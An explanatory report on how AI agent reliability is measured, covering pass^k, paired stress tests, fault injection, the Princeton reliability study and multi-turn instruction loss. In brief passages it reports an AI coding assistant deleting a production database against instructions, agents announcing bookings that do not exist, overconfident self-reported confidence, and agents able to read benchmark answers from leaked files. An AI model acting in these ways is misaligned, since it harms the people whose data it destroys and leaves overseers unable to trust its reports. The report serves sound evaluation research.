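# Measuring AI reliability under accumulated context, adversarial framing and failure

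## What a score on fresh inputs leaves out

Most of what the public knows about the abilities of AI systems comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. The headline figure is usually the share of tasks a system completed. Reliability is a separate property. A reliable system consistently completes the tasks within its ability, even when conditions get worse. For systems that run on language models, this can happen in at least three ways: the history behind a request grows long and contains earlier mistakes, someone words a request to mislead or pressure the system, or a tool breaks partway through the work.

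*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an ordinary benchmark, tests how an assistant handles flight bookings at a small artificial airline with 300 flights, 500 customers and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the passenger. The assistant has thirteen tools for reading and changing the airline's records, and must follow a written policy. In one task, the passenger wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the assistant should refuse and propose cancelling the ticket and buying a new one. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the airline's database matches the only correct final state and that the replies contained any figures the passenger needed, then scores the task one or zero.

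Scoring the database makes sense because an agent can announce a booking that does not exist. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates this problem with the same kind of assistant. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant can break the policy by acting without the customer's explicit consent and still earn the point.

### What the benchmark holds fixed

Each attempt starts from the same clean database and a new conversation. Anthropic recommends a clean start for agent tests because leftover files can make several attempts fail for the same reason, or give an agent clues from an earlier attempt. This is right for measuring ability, but it means the assistant never has to work with records it damaged in an earlier conversation.

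Yao and colleagues revised each passenger's instructions until only one outcome was possible, and every repeat of a task uses the same instructions. A language model generates the passenger's phrasing, so it varies a little, but nobody deliberately varies how much pressure the passenger applies. The score therefore cannot show whether a more insistent passenger would have got a forbidden change.

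The tools also work reliably. The airline's booking functions are deterministic code. They return an error if the assistant supplies a payment number missing from the customer's profile, but they do not go down for maintenance or return an outdated timetable.

Designers hold these things constant because nobody can rank two systems that faced different passengers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, puts comparability first among its design principles and also recommends that test conditions resemble real use as far as is practical. Those aims conflict when real use includes broken tools, and the guidance leaves tests of agents and adversarial probing to other documents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the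 US standards institute NIST, likewise describes automated benchmarks as a common measuring instrument that cannot meet every evaluation objective.

Even under fixed conditions, many evaluators try each task only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) objects that many papers report only the single-attempt success rate, too often from one run. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) makes the same point about SWE-bench and WebArena, well-known tests of programming and web browsing. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that such a figure gives no information about whether the agent would succeed on the same task tomorrow.

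### Model, harness and accumulated state

The booking assistant is an *agent*: a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools, together with the software around it. That software is the *harness*. It builds the text that the model reads, runs the tool calls that the model writes, and handles errors and retries. Some authors call it a scaffold. (An "evaluation harness" is something else, the program that runs a benchmark from end to end.)

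Anthropic and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) both treat the model and its harness as a single system under test. This matters for stress tests because the harness can hide a failure from the model. Suppose the airline's fare service times out and the harness retries twice without adding anything to the model's text. The booking goes through, but the evaluator has learned nothing about how the model handles a timeout. The result may be different if the harness passes the timeout message on. Because a robustness score measures the model and harness together, a comparison between models needs the same harness, time limits and computing resources. In a piece on infrastructure, Anthropic argues that agents with different time limits and computing resources are not taking the same test.

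The *context* is all the text a model reads before its next output, including its own earlier outputs. For the booking agent, it contains the airline's policy, the conversation, the results of each lookup, and everything the agent has written. If the agent wrote "Tuesday" for a Wednesday flight ten messages ago, the wrong day is still in the context, and nothing marks it as less reliable than the correct fare. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary integrity checks are little help with this kind of mistake, because the stored text is false but has not been corrupted.

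Context is one part of the *accumulated state*, which is everything that earlier steps leave behind. The rest is in stored memory (a note that a customer prefers morning flights) and in outside systems (a seat on hold, a charged card). A change in an outside system is a *side effect*. Side effects can remain after the agent's own text is corrected, as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against instructions.

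*Adversarial framing* is wording or a circumstance that pushes a system towards a wrong answer or a forbidden action without giving a good reason for it. An example is a passenger writing, without proof, that another employee has already approved the change. If the passenger supplies a document that the policy accepts, the agent should change course. A test that penalised every change of course would therefore reward agents for ignoring valid evidence.

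### Faults, errors, failures and recovery

Researchers on agents now borrow their terms for things going wrong from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that deals with systems people can justifiably trust. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines these terms. A *fault* is a cause, an *error* is the wrong state it produces, and a *failure* occurs when the system does not do what it was meant to do.

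Say the airline has moved a flight from 9:40 to 7:10, but the search tool returns the old timetable. The old timetable is the fault, the 9:40 in the agent's context is the error, and the failure occurs when the agent confirms a 9:40 departure to the passenger. Many errors never become failures. For example, the agent might look the flight up again and get the current time before it confirms anything to the passenger.

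The labels depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. The people who run the timetable service would call the stale answer a failure, but it is an external fault when the agent is the system being judged. Avižienis and colleagues add that an external fault does harm only if the system already has a weakness that lets the fault affect it. The same applies to adversarial framing, since the passenger's invented approval is harmless unless the model tends to accept such claims.

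*Recovery* means reaching the goal or stopping safely after a fault, without leaving lasting damage. If the reservation system is down all afternoon, an agent can recover by reporting the outage and handing the passenger to a member of staff, but not by making up a confirmation number. Wang and colleagues also distinguish completing a task from terminating safely, and point out that restoring an agent's own state doesn't undo its effects on other people's systems.

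A *deployment gate* is a test or review that a system has to pass before its owner releases it or gives it more autonomy. For example, the airline might let the agent answer questions for a month, then allow it to issue refunds only if it passes a set of tests.

### Repeating the task: pass@k and pass^k

Outcomes vary even under identical conditions because language models usually generate text with some randomness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that setting the randomness parameter to zero does not remove all of this variation. The way providers batch requests can by itself change an output.

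Two measures describe what happens over k attempts at each task. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses it for programming, where automatic tests can identify a working program among the attempts. *pass^k*, read "pass hat k", is the probability that all k attempts succeed, averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced it for work like customer service, where every attempt reaches a real customer. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and attempts are independent, that task contributes p^k to pass^k and 1 − (1 − p)^k to pass@k. At k = 1, both measures equal the average success rate.

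Two booking agents can each succeed 90% of the time but fail in different ways. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of completing any given task. The predictable agent completes every task except one kind that makes up 10% of the total, such as bookings that include an infant.

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic: 0.9 on every task | 0.90 | almost 1.00 | 0.43 |
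| Predictable: nine tasks always, the tenth never | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The 0.43 is 0.9 raised to the eighth power. A benchmark that runs each task once will give both agents about 90%, but the difference between them matters to an airline. The airline can send every booking with an infant to a human and trust the predictable agent with the rest, whereas the erratic agent could fail on any booking. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues for repeated runs on the grounds that a fixed and identifiable set of failures permits targeted mitigation. This advantage depends on somebody having identified the set. Where wrong attempts are harmless and easy to spot, the erratic agent is the better choice, since with retries it will eventually succeed on every task.

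A common shortcut estimates pass^k by raising the average success rate to the power k. Anthropic explains pass^k this way, with a 75% success rate giving about 42% over three trials. The shortcut is correct for a single task, but it gives only a lower bound for a whole benchmark, because tasks differ in difficulty. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that, in general, when trials share a hidden condition that shifts their chance of success, pass^k is at least as large as average success to the power k. The task itself is one such condition. For k = 2, the gap between the two is exactly the variance of the success rate across tasks, which is zero for the erratic agent and 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09 for the predictable one. A wide gap means that failures cluster, and the evaluator should find out where.

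Estimating pass^k from a handful of runs can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose an evaluator runs one booking task four times and gets three successes. Four attempts make six possible pairs, and both attempts succeeded in three of those pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.50. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.75 gives 0.56, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average. In general, with c successes in n trials, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* documents the opposite bias for pass@k, where the corresponding shortcut gives estimates that are too low.

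Pass^k can never exceed average success, so a weak agent scores badly even if it is consistent. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, corrects for this by dividing pass^k by average success. With k = 8, this ratio would be 0.48 for the erratic agent and 1.00 for the predictable agent.

But neither measure tests an agent under stress. Each repeat in *τ-bench* uses the same database and the same instructions to the passenger, so even a perfect pass^8 only describes behaviour with an empty history and working tools.

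### Adding one stress: the paired test

A *paired test* compares a model's results on the same task with and without one stress. The run without the stress is the *baseline run*. Because the task, model and harness stay the same, the evaluator can attribute a consistent difference in results to the stress.

Testing one stress at a time takes care. If the stress is a wrong date in the history, the baseline needs a history of the same length with the right date. Otherwise, a lower score could be due to either the mistake or the extra length. A stress can also change what counts as a correct result. If the reservation system is permanently down, the grader has to accept a safe stop, or every agent will fail regardless of how it behaves.

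Suppose now that two agents each attempt 100 booking changes while the fare service keeps timing out, and each completes 57. On the raw score under stress they are equal. The baseline runs tell them apart:

| Agent | Solved in baseline | Solved under stress | Lost, among tasks solved in baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 60 | 57 | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Fragile | 95 | 57 | 38 of 95 (40%) |

Both agents fail 43 tasks under stress, and neither solves a task under stress that it missed in the baseline. For the limited agent, 40 of those failures are bookings it could not handle even in the baseline. Only 5 of the fragile agent's failures are of that kind, and the timeouts caused the other 38. The limited agent needs a better model or clearer instructions, while the fragile agent may need only sensible retry code in its harness. A raw score under stress combines inability and fragility, so the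 loss among tasks solved in the baseline should be reported with it.

In real results, some tasks also go from failed to solved. An agent that drops from 60 solved tasks to 48 may have lost 12 and gained none, or lost 18 and gained 6. The loss among originally solved tasks is 20% in the first case and 30% in the second. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares settings with McNemar's test, which is standard for paired yes-or-no outcomes and uses only the tasks whose result changed. If the stress had no effect, a changed task would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time.

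The conditional figure has its own weakness, because chance alone can lower it. An agent with a 0.6 chance of solving each task, run twice without stress, would solve about 60 of 100 tasks the first time and only about 36 of those 60 the second time. That would look like a 40% loss even though the conditions were the same. The overall score would be about 60 both times. An evaluator should therefore report both figures, and should repeat the baseline to measure how many solved tasks fail on a second run without stress. A stricter definition of "solved" also helps. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* counts a task as consistently solved only if every repeated run succeeds.

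It is also hard to compare two agents on this figure because they solved different sets of tasks in the baseline. The fragile agent's 95 solved tasks probably include harder bookings than the limited agent's 60, and a timeout may do the most harm on those harder bookings. A fair comparison would use only the tasks that both agents solved in the baseline.

### Where the method comes from

*Fault injection*, a practice older than language models, means deliberately breaking part of a system or its environment to find out how the system responds. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, injected physical faults into prototypes to check whether the protective mechanisms worked. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, used a quantity called coverage to connect such experiments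 to estimates of dependability in operation. Avižienis and colleagues define this coverage as the probability that a protection works, given that the fault or error has occurred. A similar measure for an agent is the share of baseline-solved tasks that it still solves under stress, which adds the condition that the agent could do the task to begin with.

The numbers were then used in decisions about what to allow into service. Research for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, examined fault injection as a way to get coverage figures for digital control systems in power plants, in order to inform regulatory guidance and improve licensing. Aviation certification aims for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour, according to Rabanser and colleagues. They draw on such industries for their own four dimensions of reliability (consistency, robustness, predictability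 and safety), and suggest that an organisation could likewise set a deployment gate, with minimum scores an agent must reach before it moves from a sandboxed pilot to production.

Ideas from classical reliability engineering only partly apply to AI agents, though. Classical reliability is the probability of working without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues concede that agents lack the three things this definition requires: an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of demands, and a bounded set of operating conditions. A reactor's designers can list the signals that a protection system will receive, but nobody can list what passengers will type to a booking agent. Coverage also holds only for the faults that testers assumed, and Avižienis and colleagues treat a mismatch between assumed and actual faults as a separate shortfall. A booking agent may survive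 every timeout that its testers inject and still use a stale timetable to confirm the 9:40 flight, because the timetable arrived promptly and without an error message.

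## A twelve-metric reliability profile of fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues turned their four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics and applied them to fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. That conclusion depends heavily on how the metrics are calculated.

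Each model ran as an agent on two benchmarks, with one harness for each. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and each question has one short correct answer. The other benchmark is the airline part of *τ-bench*. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 tasks, because an audit by Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions in the other 24. The agents attempted every task five times under identical conditions. In separate runs, they faced reworded instructions, tool failures or changed data formats.

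The evaluators set the randomness parameter to zero wherever they could. Providers do not offer this setting for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so those models ran on their defaults. Comparisons of consistency between reasoning models and the others are therefore not quite like for like.

### Consistency

An agent's outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs in which it solved the task, and the metric averages this over all tasks. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the formula measures only whether the runs agree on success or failure, so five different wrong answers to a GAIA question count as full agreement. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent solves 12.9% of the tasks and scores 0.84 for outcome consistency, level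 with the best.

The predictable booking agent scores 1.00 and the erratic one averages about 0.71 over five runs, although both succeed 90% of the time. The erratic agent's score would settle at 0.64 with unlimited runs, but five runs sometimes agree by luck, which raises the average. For the same reason, an agent that succeeds at random half the time averages 0.20 over five runs instead of zero.

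An early version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to any task with mixed results, so four successes in five scored the same as three. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains the correction and credits the four readers who spotted the error. Before the fix, *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's post announcing the preprint, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The fifteen agents score between 0.58 and 0.84 on the current GAIA page.

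Two more metrics compare what an agent did in different runs of the same task. One compares the mix of action types, such as how much searching and file reading the agent did. The other compares the order of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. On GAIA the agents score 0.71 to 0.90 for mix and 0.53 to 0.79 for order. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and interpret it as a limitation in planning. But under these formulas the order score can never exceed the mix score, because any difference in the mix also requires edits to the sequence. Only the size of the gap could be evidence about planning, and it is hard to interpret because the two metrics measure distance differently.

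The fourth consistency metric measures how much an agent's use of resources such as cost, running time and the number of calls varies. It divides the standard deviation of each by its mean and averages these ratios. If the average is x, the score is exp(−x). An average of 0.5 therefore gives a score of 0.61, which is GPT-5.5's score on GAIA.

### Robustness

Each of the three robustness metrics is accuracy under a stress divided by baseline accuracy, capped at 1. The limited agent in the earlier example would score 57/60, or 0.95, and the fragile agent 57/95, or 0.60. Because the ratio uses totals, tasks that an agent solves only under stress can offset tasks that it fails only under stress.

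For the wording test, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. A request for "the most recent census data available" became "latest census pls". Automatic filters removed leftover formatting and very short texts. If a paraphrase lost an important detail, the resulting failure would count against the agent.

The models differed more in how well they handled rewording than in how they handled any other stress. Scores on GAIA range from 0.66 to 1.00. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.69, meaning it lost almost a third of its accuracy when questions were reworded, while the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.88. Most of the leading models lost little on *τ-bench*. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's tools leave few ways to act on a misreading, whereas misreading a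 GAIA question can lead an agent to run a completely different search.

The format test renames data fields, switches a 24-hour clock to a 12-hour one and wraps replies in an extra layer. On GAIA, every agent kept at least 91% of its accuracy under these changes. Tool faults also did little damage, with fourteen of the fifteen agents scoring 0.95 or more. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models cope with real technical failures but struggle with changes in phrasing.

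The fault test gives weak support to the first half of that claim. Each tool call had a 0.2 chance of a fault, but in the published pseudocode the wrapper around the tools automatically retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.105, so the agent sees a fault on only about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would see no faults in about four tasks in five. Nine in ten of the injected faults also produced explicit errors, such as timeouts and server errors. A high score may therefore largely reflect the retry code.

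### Predictability

After finishing a task, each agent rated its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. The main predictability metric, based on the Brier score, is one minus the average squared gap between confidence, as a fraction, and the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that claims 0.9 loses 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. If it claims 0.9 every time and succeeds on 60% of tasks, it scores 0.67. Claiming 0.6 every time would raise that to 0.76.

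An agent that always claims certainty gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. On *τ-bench*, Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence in every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 59.0% of the verified airline tasks and scored 0.60 for predictability. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 82.1% and scored 0.83. The predictability score for these models is close to their accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy.

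Wrong answer keys distort the score further, because an agent that is confident in a correct solution then looks overconfident. On all 50 airline tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% for accuracy and 0.56 for predictability. On the 26 verified tasks, it scored 71.8% and 0.78.

Two other metrics measure different parts of predictability. Calibration measures whether answers given with, say, 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence matches its overall success rate better, but is a poorer guide to which answers are wrong. An airline needs good discrimination if it wants to pass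 doubtful cases to its staff.

An outside review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public research reviews, criticizes the use of self-reported confidence because it can shift with the phrasing of the question. Rabanser and colleagues used self-reports because ordinary customers cannot inspect the models' internal workings and have no other practical way to measure confidence.

### Safety

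Safety in this study covers only how often an agent breaks a rule during a task and how bad the breach is. GPT-4o checked the record of each run against a list of constraints. For the airline, these included verifying the customer's identity and refunding the correct amount. Each task with a violation gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, based on its worst violation. The safety score is one minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average weight of those tasks.

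Suppose one booking agent commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of its tasks, and another commits a mild violation in 4%. The first scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 and the second 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, so both have a safety score of 0.99, even though the first might be wiping customer records while the second makes small mistakes. Averaging safety with three other dimensions would make the violations even harder to see, reducing either loss from 0.01 to 0.0025. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of the overall score and treat any drop in it as violating a hard constraint.

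Recent models break fewer rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 12% of the verified airline tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 3%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common type of violation across all the models.

These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and PREreview's reviewer points out that its reliability as a judge of harm is not fully established. The conversion to weights also softens some of its grades. The instructions given to GPT-4o class exposed personal data as high severity, at 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale, but scores in that range receive the medium weight of 0.5.

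### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The table gives exact values for Google's models, taken from their provider page, and for GPT-5.5, taken from its Princeton *Agent* page. The *τ-bench* rows cover the 26 verified tasks.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Robustness | Predictability | Overall |
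|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | *τ-bench* | 59.0% | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
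| Gemini 3.5 Flash | *τ-bench* | 80.8% | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *τ-bench* | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *τ-bench* | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | *τ-bench* | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, about a year later, accuracy on GAIA rose by 32.5 points, while reliability rose by only 0.10, from 0.74. Because reliability had less room to rise, a fairer measure is the share of the remaining shortfall that each model removed. On GAIA, the newer Flash model cut failures by 61% and the reliability shortfall by 38%. On *τ-bench*, it roughly halved both. The newer Pro model halved failures on GAIA but cut the reliability shortfall by less than a fifth. On *τ-bench*, it cut failures by 37% and the reliability shortfall by about a quarter. Reliability therefore lags in most of these comparisons,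 and it lags more on GAIA's open-ended questions than on *τ-bench*'s more orderly airline tasks.

The lag is clearest in consistency. On *τ-bench*, the Flash model's consistency rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. About half of its gain in reliability came from predictability, which an overconfident agent improves just by being right more often. Across all fifteen agents, with figures averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy correlates at about 0.93 with predictability but only 0.54 with consistency. Its correlation with the overall reliability score is 0.92, which is high for a score meant to measure something separate from accuracy.

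The choice of weights matters too. A PREreview reviewer notes that a bank would care far more about serious harm than about variable running costs, and that an equal-weight average may count correlated metrics twice. The average can also give very different agents the same score. One agent on GAIA solves 25.7% of the tasks and scores 0.82 for reliability, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solves 76.2%. Rabanser and colleagues accept such results because a weak system can be dependable within its limits, but the overall score alone is therefore not enough for choosing an agent.

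The evidence is also narrow. With only 26 airline tasks, each task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. A different harness might change the results, and a profile can depend heavily on the setting: GPT-5.5's consistency was 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other. While preparing the final version, the evaluators found that agents could get GAIA answers from a file in their working directory or from copies of the benchmark online, and that file paths revealed which benchmark was being run. They fixed all three problems and added a missing component whose absence had made every spreadsheet task fail.

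The study largely omits adversarial framing and accumulated context, two of this report's three kinds of stress. Rabanser and colleagues excluded adversarial attacks. They used GPT-4o to check whether airline agents gave in to false claims of authority, but did not vary how much pressure the passenger applied. They also did not vary the length of the history or plant mistakes in it, so the scores cannot isolate the effect of accumulated context. They list errors that compound over long sessions as future work.

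### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be reliable, since a model that never fails is perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence every time. They argue that this means little in practice for models below perfect accuracy. Current agents still fail often on realistic tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues expect that to continue as benchmarks get harder. Two models with the same accuracy can also fail in quite different ways. On GAIA, for example, one agent solved 34.4% of the tasks and another 33.2%, but tool faults did not reduce the first agent's accuracy and reduced the second's by 38%.

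The argument from harder benchmarks is the weakest part of this reply. An airline automating refunds has no reason to care whether researchers have found harder tasks. If an agent gets 99.99% of real refund requests right, that may well be enough for refunds. The remaining disagreement is about how accurate an agent must be. In their post, Rabanser and colleagues put the threshold for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%, and doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. For an airline with 10,000 refunds a month, 99% accuracy means 100 wrong refunds and 99.9% means ten.

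The post also concedes that reliability may be improving slowly only in comparison with accuracy. A straight line through the preprint's results would reach 100% reliability in three years. The post rejects this projection, predicting that the step from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. There is not yet enough data to tell which projection is right.

The objection is weakest against robustness, because accuracy under clean conditions doesn't measure it. Evaluators have to test how models handle garbled requests and broken tools separately, or include those conditions in the definition of accuracy.

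### Repetition, wording and faults together

Rabanser and colleagues apply one stress at a time, so their results cannot show whether a badly worded request makes a tool failure harder to handle. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) varies repetition, wording and faults together. The benchmark has 20 short tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and a program checks the final state of the records. Gupta reports results as R(k, ε, λ), which is pass^k when the wording changes with strength ε and tools fail with intensity λ.

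In the experiments, k was 2, ε was 0, 0.1 or 0.2, and λ was 0 or 0.2. At the highest ε, requests could include paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. At the higher λ, about 17.5% of tool calls went wrong and the agent had to deal with the result itself, a much higher rate than the roughly 2% in the Princeton study. About half of these faults were timeouts and rate limits, and the rest were incomplete, outdated or reformatted data.

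Gupta ran two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in two types of harness. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its own failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the most heavily altered wording, averaged over runs with and without faults. Gupta reports 84.0% for altered wording and faults together. GPT-4o's success rates at each level of wording were within two percentage points of Gemini's. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, which gives some reason to doubt that the added self-review helps.

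The effect of wording agrees with the Princeton results, but the exact numbers deserve little trust. The experiment's 1,280 runs are divided among conditions, leaving 40 pairs of runs per model for each combination of wording and faults, so a pass^2 figure has to be a multiple of 2.5%. Gupta presents 96.9% and 84.0% as pass^2 figures, but neither is a multiple of 2.5%. The first matches 155 successes in 160 single runs. The 87.5% reported for the travel tasks also doesn't match any whole number of successes in five tasks run twice, even after pooling the three levels of wording. Gupta also names rate limits as the most damaging fault, based on a difference of only two runs (75 successes in 80, against 77 with mixed faults).

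A joint design is still the right way to find out whether stresses compound, but estimating how much one stress worsens another takes about four times as many runs as estimating the average effect of either to the same precision. Twenty tasks were few even for estimating the average effect.

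## Instructions given over several turns

The Princeton study reworded requests but did not vary the number of messages used to make them. People often begin with a rough request and add details later. By the time they add the last detail, the context already contains several replies to an incomplete request. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse models do in that situation in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They first posted the paper in 2025, and it won an award in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

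### One instruction in five messages

The test starts from an instruction that an existing benchmark can already grade, and splits it into pieces called shards. One arithmetic problem is about Josh, who buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. The model has to find his profit, which is $70,000 (a new value of $200,000 minus $130,000 in costs). In the sharded version, the same facts arrive in five messages:

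1. Josh, a friend of the user, has sold his home, and the user wants to know his profit.
2. Josh paid $80,000 for the house.
3. He spent $50,000 on repairs.
4. The value of the house rose by 150%.
5. The user has nothing to add and asks for the profit again.

If a model answers after the second message, it has to invent a sale price, and that price stays in the context as later messages give the real figures.

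A language model proposed the shards. Laban and colleagues then put all the shards of each instruction into one message and discarded the instruction if performance fell below 80% of its original level. They reviewed the rest by hand. This left 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, arithmetic, table captions, and summaries of about twenty documents.

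GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has the whole instruction and reveals at most one shard per message, choosing the one that best fits the conversation. If the assistant asks about repairs, the user can supply the repair bill. Nobody warns the assistant that details are missing. The conversation ends when the assistant gives a correct answer or the shards run out, and only its best attempt counts. This favours the sharded version, because a model may get five attempts at calculating Josh's profit instead of one.

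The baseline run, called FULL, uses the original instruction. A lower score in the sharded run could mean that the splitting lost information or that the new wording was confusing. A control called CONCAT checks this by putting all the shards in one message as a bulleted list. Models' CONCAT scores were 95.1% of their FULL scores, so neither explanation accounts for much of the loss. The 80% filter had already removed the worst cases. However, CONCAT cannot show whether the loss comes from spreading the facts over several messages or from the model's own replies in between.

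### Aptitude and unreliability

Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each condition, and each attempt received a score from 0 to 100. Laban and colleagues define *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of those ten scores, which is roughly how well the model does on a good run. *Unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one. They calculate both measures for each instruction and average them over all instructions.

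Suppose two models each average 60% on ten arithmetic problems. The first always solves six and never solves the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The second solves each of nine problems in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the tenth, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 90. The two models differ as the predictable and erratic booking agents do.

Four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers, and the measures are coarse for these. With ten runs, any problem a model solves between two and eight times scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability. A model that drops from ten successes to two therefore shows no loss of aptitude. A small loss of aptitude means only that the model can still succeed on some runs, possibly few.

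### How large is the loss?

Laban and colleagues tested fifteen models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores fell by an average of 39% from FULL to the sharded version, with each model losing between about 34% and 50%. Aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. For a typical instruction, good and bad runs differed by about 50 points. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

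The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, show how much the loss depends on the task:

| Task | FULL | CONCAT | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Tool calls | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Arithmetic | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

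Unreliability also rose when instructions were split much less finely than one fact per message. On a set of complex instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with one message to 49 with two. Setting the randomness parameter to zero for both the assistant and the simulated user did little to prevent this. GPT-4o's unreliability was then about 3 points on full instructions and 30 on sharded ones, because a one-word difference early in a conversation can change everything after it.

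The loss did not appear in translation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a ten-sentence German document about as well when the user supplied it two sentences at a time as when they received it whole. Each new pair of sentences adds to the translation without changing the earlier part, while the repair bill changes Josh's profit. Laban and colleagues therefore expect the loss mainly in tasks where a new detail forces the model to revise its whole answer.

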